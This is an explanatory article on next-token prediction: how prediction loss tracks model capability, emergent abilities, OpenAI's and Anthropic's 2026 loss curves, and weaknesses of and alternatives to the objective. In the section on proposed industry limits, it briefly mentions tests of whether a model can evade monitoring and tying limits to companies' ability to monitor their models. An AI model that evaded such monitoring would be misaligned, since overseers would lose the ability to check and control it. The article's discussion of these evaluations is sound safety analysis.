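Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. So although people wrote nearly all of GPT-3's training text, a perfect predictor of that text would need abilities that people lack. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8633 = 89 × 97". The author could choose 89 and 97 first and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right has to find the factors of 8633, which is harder. For large primes, no known factoring method is fast enough.

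Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, but a model has to predict those results from the description of the method. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text. A network can't necessarily acquire every ability that training rewards, and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers.

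Li and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found language models were consistently better than humans at predicting the next token. But better prediction doesn't automatically lead to better answers, because an accurate predictor of human text also reproduces common human mistakes.

A model can play chess better than the players it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to predict moves in games between humans. A model trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000 played at a level of about 1,500 when it chose its moves at a low temperature.

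For example, suppose that in one position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 0.40 and each mistake 0.10. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the best move rises to 0.73, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. In effect, the model takes a vote among all the players, and the best move wins because the mistakes are split among six moves.

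The method fails if most players make the same mistake, because a low temperature makes that mistake even more likely. At best, it selects the strongest move that some player would already consider. It also needs players who differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues' model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outperform those players in the same way, which they attribute to less variety in the data.

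Sutskever has suggested another route. A model that has learned how insight and skill affect what people write might predict what an imaginary person with more of both would write. This would require the model to extrapolate beyond every author in its training data, which the chess results don't test. Text also lacks the results of experiments nobody has done. A model could sometimes infer those results from known facts, but otherwise someone would have to do the experiment.

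AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026, showing that models trained largely on human text can now go beyond what any person had achieved. Those models had post-training as well as pretraining, so their results don't show how far next-token prediction alone could have gone.

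## How closely does capability follow prediction loss?

Base models with a lower loss generally do better on tests, and the loss predicts their average scores quite well. It predicts much less reliably when a particular ability will appear, and it doesn't reflect most of what post-training adds. The link between loss and capability became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use the loss to help set limits on their own progress.

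### Abilities that appear suddenly

The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some test scores stay flat and then rise steeply. Accuracy on two-digit addition, for example, improves abruptly among the GPT-3 models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases and defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on these tasks stay near chance over a wide range of sizes, so results from small models don't show that a rise is coming.

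The table shows where some of these abilities first appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

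GPT-3 failed at WiC, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its decoder-only design was the cause. But PaLM, a later decoder-only model from Google, succeeded with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

Some prompting methods also help only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations or more.

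### Can the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their argument that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable improvement.

Exact match, a common example of such a metric, gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token probability p. If the program samples each token from the model's probabilities, the chance of producing the whole answer is p<sup>10</sup>.

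| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

As the probability per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the loss falls by 0.47 nats, but exact match gains only 11 points. From 0.80 to 0.95, the loss falls by just 0.17 nats, and exact match gains 49 points. The model improves the whole time, but most of the early improvement doesn't show up in the score. In general, for an answer of n tokens:

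chance of an exact match = exp(−n × average loss per token)

Longer answers therefore produce later and steeper jumps. This fits GPT-3's results, where five-digit sums needed a larger model than two-digit ones, though longer sums are also harder in other ways.

Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this effect. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They didn't think this settled the matter, because the falling loss doesn't predict the model size at which the score will rise. Also, many emergent tasks are multiple choice, so there is no long answer in which errors could accumulate.

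Multiple-choice scoring is still all-or-nothing on each question. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31 gets no credit, but a slightly larger model that reverses those numbers gets full credit.

More lenient scoring makes progress easier to predict. One method is to give the model multiple attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail a single try, but it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that the pass rate followed a power law in pretraining compute more closely when the model had more attempts per problem.

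Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, took the logarithms of the ordinary scores. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law described how the logarithm of accuracy changed with the training budget on several popular tests. Taking the logarithm may help because, under the formula for exact match, it turns the score into something proportional to the loss.

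Scoring can't explain every jump, because some tasks are impossible for a small enough network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which increases with the task's difficulty. Induction heads are a similar case, since they normally need two layers. These examples don't establish that the jumps in GPT-3's scores had the same cause, and GPT-3 had 96 layers, far more than induction heads need.

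### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test scores with loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models, including versions saved partway through training, on 12 datasets.

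Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached it with many parameters and little text or with few parameters and a lot of text. This helps to explain why size alone is a poor guide to ability. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and a thirteenth of the parameters. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

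On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues think they behaved differently because they are harder. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions and showed no threshold, but its answers are in a passage that comes with the question.

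To test Schaeffer's explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam datasets with continuous metrics. The same threshold appeared with the first metric, the average probability of the correct option, which needs no cutoff between right and wrong.

The second was the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. It improved both before and after the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has learned the task better. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 because it is less overconfident, though it is no better at picking the right answer.

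This is good evidence that the scoring rule doesn't create every jump. It also means that extrapolating from models with losses above the threshold would wrongly predict no improvement. The 2.2 threshold applies only to these models, because a different training text or tokenizer would change the loss. As in the theory of Michaud and colleagues, the overall loss can fall smoothly while a model learns particular skills abruptly.

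### Comparing models from different developers

Du and colleagues trained all their models with the same text, tokenizer and network design. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, looked for the same relationship among 31 public models from different organizations. They measured loss in bits per character, which allows for differences between tokenizers, and compared it with average scores on 12 benchmarks. For each area of ability, they measured loss on a matching kind of text, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

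| Area | Text for measuring the loss | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 |
| Coding | Code from GitHub | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | −0.953 |
| All three areas combined | All three kinds | −0.931 |

A correlation of −1 would mean the models lie exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as loss falls. The combined correlation of −0.931 covers only the 19 general-purpose models, because Huang and colleagues tested the specialized models only in their own area. Its square is about 0.87, so differences in loss accounted for about 87% of the variation in average scores. A straight line typically missed a model's average score by about 3 percentage points.

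The finding has several limits:

- It covers only base models. Fine-tuning trains a model on a particular kind of question and answer, so its loss on ordinary text is no longer a fair measure.
- Huang and colleagues left out poorly trained models because their scores were too noisy. The study therefore says little about the range in which Du and colleagues found thresholds.
- They gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens, which was enough for these benchmarks but doesn't test work on long documents.
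- The text has to suit the ability. A model's loss on web pages may say little about how well it writes code.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues cite a model whose scores on tests such as MMLU rose by more than 10 points when multiple-choice questions were added to its training data, while its TriviaQA score did not change. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier research in which few-shot accuracy was higher when a benchmark's terms appeared more often in the training text. Part of the correlation between loss and benchmark scores may therefore arise because some training text suits both measurements, rather than because prediction and ability are linked in general.

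### OpenAI's loss curve

Companies rarely publish the loss of their commercial models, so research on this question had relied mostly on public models. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on the company's held-out internal code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures, and the last column of the table below converts them to perplexity.

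| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a text. If both losses are measured over the same tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 100-token passage about 3 million times as probable.

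Pachocki considers prediction loss central to understanding AI progress, because most other methods draw on abilities a model already has from pretraining. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. In Kaplan's description of the plan, a company would commit not to cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

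Models can become much more capable while their prediction loss hardly changes. According to Cotra and Denain of METR, an AI evaluation organization, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over those years, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of the improvement came from post-training.

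Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability showed no break in their trends to match the faster fall in perplexity in 2026. On December 5, METR researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering can solve harder problems, but Pachocki notes that this kind of reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity.

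The sudden fall may also have a simple explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects delayed progress, and the fall may not continue at the same rate.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. It runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than earlier models and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

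Kaplan called the loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarizes three drawbacks he saw in using it as a basis for limits. The loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can change it by altering the training setup or the format of the test. A limit on the loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

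The evidence for the first drawback comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that places model ability and benchmark difficulty on a common scale, so it can compare models that haven't all been run on the same benchmarks. Anthropic added many of its own benchmarks, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

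From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

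The same table partly supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model like o1, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. This fits Kaplan's view that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum. Pachocki had proposed using loss along with other measurements, so o3 is evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but not against his whole plan.

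Kaplan instead proposes a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that a company waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train its next model.

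### How much do models improve at a fixed perplexity?

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise without a change in loss, but they cover too few models to show how much this usually contributes. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate this. The models had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

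Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each base model, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted a formula of this form:

capability = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

Capability here is measured by the public Epoch index. The coefficient c is the rate at which the index rose among models whose base models had the same perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in capability among the 19 models.

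If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it applies so directly, especially because companies under such a limit could improve only post-training and longer reasoning. They would presumably put more effort into both, making progress at a fixed perplexity faster than it was in his data. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, so the estimate can't separate better post-training from, for example, pretraining data that better prepares a model for post-training.

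He also describes an extreme way to get around a limit based on perplexity. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Real attempts to raise perplexity artificially would be less obvious.

### Code and tokenizers

Several commentators doubted that OpenAI's figures measure prediction in general. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code even if they had improved at nothing else. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other sources, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results agreed closely, and his main estimate hardly changed with the set he used. This makes the objection less likely to matter, though he tested open models rather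 than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer's vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95, or 0.96, per token. The 0.05 difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so without a correction the chart could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is safer because those models share a tokenizer.

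OpenAI also acknowledged that its set of held-out code is small. These problems make it hard to interpret small differences between distant points on the curve. Measuring bits per byte on a larger and more varied set of texts would remove much of the doubt.

### Forecasting abilities from the loss

Prediction loss is most reliable for comparing base models on the same text. Researchers can also use it to forecast a new base model's average score when earlier models follow a clear trend. Comparing finished models by loss is fair only if their post-training was similar. Raschka finds it striking that a measure of next-token prediction still tracks perceived performance as well as it does.

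Forecasting particular abilities is harder. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, but at the earlier rate it would take almost three years. Neither calculation shows what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Developers still have to test the finished model to learn which tasks it can do.

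## What are the weaknesses of next-token training, and what are the alternatives?

Critics raise two easily confused objections to next-token prediction. The first is that small errors during generation might add up until a long text goes wrong. The second is that on some tasks, a model might never learn to predict the right token during training. The evidence for the second objection is better, though most of it comes from small artificial tasks. Researchers have tested several other training objectives, most of which add to next-token prediction without replacing it.

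### Do errors add up?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known proponent of the first objection. Suppose a model has a probability e of choosing a wrong token at each step, and a single wrong token spoils the text. The probability that a text of n tokens is correct is then:

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7% chance (0.99<sup>500</sup>) of being correct. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% only moves the problem to longer answers, since a 5,000-token answer then has about the same chance.

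The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions behind it are doubtful. One is that every departure from a single correct text is an error, although most answers can be worded in many ways. Another is that the error rate is the same at every token, but errors may cluster in a few hard cases. If half the tokens were wrong in 2% of answers and none were wrong in the rest, the average error rate would still be 1%, but 98% of answers would be correct.

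The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one wrong 5% of the time. Without checking its work, the model completes the task 0.6% of the time. If it tests each step, catches 99% of its mistakes and redoes the step whenever it catches one, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

Current models are far more reliable on long tasks than the argument suggests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. If such a task took 100,000 tokens and any wrong token made the model fail, that success rate would require an error rate of about 1 in 144,000 tokens. More plausibly, the models make mistakes and fix many of them. Post-training contributed to this reliability, but writing one token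 at a time evidently doesn't prevent long, accurate work.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that LeCun assumes training has produced an accurate predictor. With such a predictor, a program that checks the output and backtracks might recover a good plan after an occasional error, but if training has failed, there is no good plan to recover. The chain rule guarantees that some next-token predictor can represent any given distribution of texts, but not that training will find it.

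### A path-finding task that training doesn't teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task to show how training can fail. Several arms of equal length extend from a central point, and the model has to list the points on the way from the centre to the end of one arm. With two arms, the graph might be:

- 7 → 12 → 4 → 58
- 7 → 31 → 90 → 26

The prompt gives the links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (26). The right answer is 7, 31, 90, 26. Working backwards is easy, because only one link leads to 26, only one leads to 90, and so on. The hard part of working forwards is choosing between 12 and 31.

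Because of teacher forcing, the context already contains 31 when the model predicts 90, so the model only needs to find the link that starts with 31. The same shortcut works for 26. The model quickly learns to predict these later tokens without planning, after which they provide almost no training signal.

That leaves the first choice, 31, which the network can't predict with a shortcut. It has to carry out the whole backward search internally, and a partly correct search doesn't lower the loss on this one token. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 possible procedures, and only the correct one would do better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under assumptions like these, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

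They trained models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (a network without attention layers), on 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with five arms. The researchers confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut by supplying a random first step. The models almost always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

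Two changes to training helped. When the models had to write the path backwards, even small ones trained from scratch could learn the task. The other change, teacherless training, replaced the revealed answer with uninformative tokens, so that the model had to predict the entire path from the prompt. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit the training data.

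### How general is the failure?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested newer models on a version of the task that asks only for the first step. The models still have to make the hard choice, but they have no revealed answer to exploit. The table shows the longest arms on which models did detectably better than chance.

| Model | How it learned the task | Steps of lookahead |
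|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Next-token training can teach some planning, but an enormous increase in scale extended it by only a few steps. The limit remained after the shortcut was removed, which suggests that the main problem is the weak signal from a single all-or-nothing choice.

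The network can carry out longer searches than it can learn from training on problems of that length. Models fine-tuned on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, while models fine-tuned on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed short problems with long ones. When models learned to write out the backward search before answering, they solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. Ordinary text contains both easy and hard problems, and some of it shows intermediate steps, so training on it may work better than training on these graphs.

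Models can also succeed when they have memorized the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a transformer on the individual links of one very large graph and on complete paths to some of its end points. The model could then find paths to other end points. Its vectors for the points reflected how many steps apart they were, even for pairs that never appeared together in training. This turns a long search into a choice of the nearest neighbour. The researchers couldn't fully explain why this arrangement develops, since storing each link separately would predict the links equally well.

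Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. A novelist may first invent a backstory that will resolve the plot, then open the book with the conflict. A model trained on the finished novel has both the conflict and the backstory in its context when it predicts the resolution, so it may never learn to plan them together. They didn't test this on real stories. The experiments on rhyming couplets show that a language model can at least plan to the end of a line.

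### Open-ended tasks

The path-finding task has one right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks with many valid answers, where the aim is to produce varied and original ones. One task is modelled on the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The easiest way to write this joke is to start with "sneakers" and look for two words connected to it, but that word comes last in the text.

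In the artificial version, a model learns to write two "siblings" followed by their shared "parent". When it predicts the parent, both siblings are already in the context, so it can look up the parent they share. Training therefore does little to make it choose the parent before writing the siblings. Instead it learns which pairs of children are siblings, and this takes much more data. With 10 parents and 50 children each, there are 500 links between parents and children but about 25,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

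Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training raised this share nearly fivefold for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks that involve finding connections. Models trained only on the next token mostly failed by repeating their training examples.

The gap should narrow with more training data, and it was small in a test on real text. Larger models trained with the teacherless objective wrote slightly more varied news summaries of the same quality, while smaller models showed no gain in variety. The results are better evidence that next-token training can use data inefficiently than that it prevents originality.

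### The reversal curse

A more familiar weakness is that models often fail to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they learned. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each phrased in 30 different ways.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
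|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model trained on names followed by descriptions was prompted with a description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. The failure concerns facts stored in the parameters, since models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

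The training objective may explain the reversal curse. When a sentence begins with a name, the model is trained to predict the description from the name, and the loss on that sentence never involves predicting the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on the forward order leaves the parameters needed for the reverse order at zero.

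*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that not every sentence has a valid reverse. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't mean that the answer to "Name an actor" should always be Tom Cruise. A fair test needs a fact that identifies one person or thing in each direction.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given one of those parents. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

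Later models are better at recalling facts in reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than those in the original order, so the models could often recognize an answer they couldn't produce.

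Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the association but has trouble recalling the fact. That may be true of well-documented facts, which can appear in both orders across a large training set. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the GPT-3 experiment, which used invented facts so that the model could learn each one in only one order.

One remedy is to change the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, without reversing the words within names. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same total compute.

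### Better accuracy on likely answers

Next-token training also affects tasks in which probability should not matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." was shifted by 12 places, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12.

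Accuracy also depended on how likely the correct answer was as English text. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

| Model | Task | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Decoding a shifted alphabet | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
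| o1 | Decoding a shifted alphabet | 92% | 47% |

A preference for likely words helps to predict ordinary text. Suppose the letters favour the correct word over another by ten to one, but the other word is 100 times more common in that context. A predictor that combines the two gives the correct word a probability of only 9%. This is reasonable if the text might contain a typing error, but not for a cipher, which has exactly one right answer.

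Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. On some tasks, o1 was almost equally accurate on common and rare versions but used many more tokens on the rare ones. For example, it formed acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words with at least 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens for the second letters. These results are from 2024, and the best models have improved greatly since then, so we can't tell from them how large the effect is now.

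### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from each position. Gloeckle and colleagues proposed this form of it in 2024. If K is the number of tokens and L<sub>k</sub> is the cross-entropy loss on the token k places ahead, the total loss is:

L = L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub> + … + L<sub>K</sub>

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. The others use extra layers. Developers can discard these layers after training and generate text in the usual way, or keep them to speed up generation by drafting several tokens at once for the main model to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used multi-token prediction in DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model released in December 2024.

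Predicting further ahead makes the shortcut in the path-finding task less useful, because the model has to predict later points before it has seen the earlier ones. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction succeeds on planning tasks such as this one. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two versions of it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved them perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues also note that multi-token prediction can harm models with around 300 million parameters.

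Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found another drawback of multi-token prediction. They trained a tiny model on two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. Training it to predict two tokens ahead also strengthened the move from A to D, which appears in neither route. Both C and D lead to E, so training the model to predict E from A favours both of them. They reduced such errors on larger graphs by also training the model to predict the internal vectors it will compute when it reaches later positions.

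### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model doesn't have to write from left to right. In the usual version, training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in some at each step until the text is complete. The training resembles BERT's, except that BERT's hid about the same share of tokens each time, while a diffusion model's hides anything from a few tokens to all of them. LLaDA, from 2025, is a language model with 8 billion parameters trained this way.

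Filling in tokens in any order suits tasks that are easier to solve backwards. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) compares diffusion and left-to-right models on the path-finding graphs, where there is only one possible step at each point when working back from the goal. On Nagarajan and colleagues' open-ended tasks, a diffusion model with 90 million parameters produced up to five times as many valid and original outputs as a next-token model of similar size.

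Training on hidden tokens also reduces the reversal curse, because the model sometimes has to predict a name from the description that follows it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested two related methods on invented celebrities. BERT scored 86.4% on reverse questions. A decoder-only Gemma model scored 45.0% when each training sentence came after a copy of itself with some tokens hidden, and close to zero with ordinary next-token training. Accuracy fell to zero for both methods when training never hid the names.

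The models still seemed to store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal vectors for each fact and its reverse and found that they were far apart and that no simple rule converted one into the other. The models had apparently learned a second association instead of learning that the two sentences state the same fact.

Standard diffusion models also make it harder to reuse computation. A causal decoder can reuse what it has stored for earlier tokens, but in these diffusion models, each newly revealed token can change the vectors at every position. Revealing many tokens in one step can compensate for this, but the model then has to choose each token before the others are fixed.

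### Predicting internal vectors

The next-token loss depends only on the scores that the network's final vector gives to tokens, so very different vectors can have almost the same loss, and training does little to favor one over another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NITP* that the final vectors become increasingly similar during training and use fewer dimensions, which may limit what the model can represent.

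Their method, Next Implicit Token Prediction (NITP), adds a second target. The final vector at each position also has to predict the vector that one of the network's early layers computes at the next position. This target carries more information than the token's identity. For instance, the early-layer vector for "bank" can reflect whether the text is about money or a river. The combined loss is:

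L = next-token loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the predicted and actual vectors point in the same direction, and λ controls how much the second target counts. In a 9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, NITP raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 5.7 points. Training took about 2% more compute, but running the trained model took no extra compute. The researchers also reported gains in other models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, but didn't test any as large as a frontier model.

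*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state. The method helped on the original path-finding task with 200,000 examples, but the paper describes this evidence as suggestive and "not conclusive".

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

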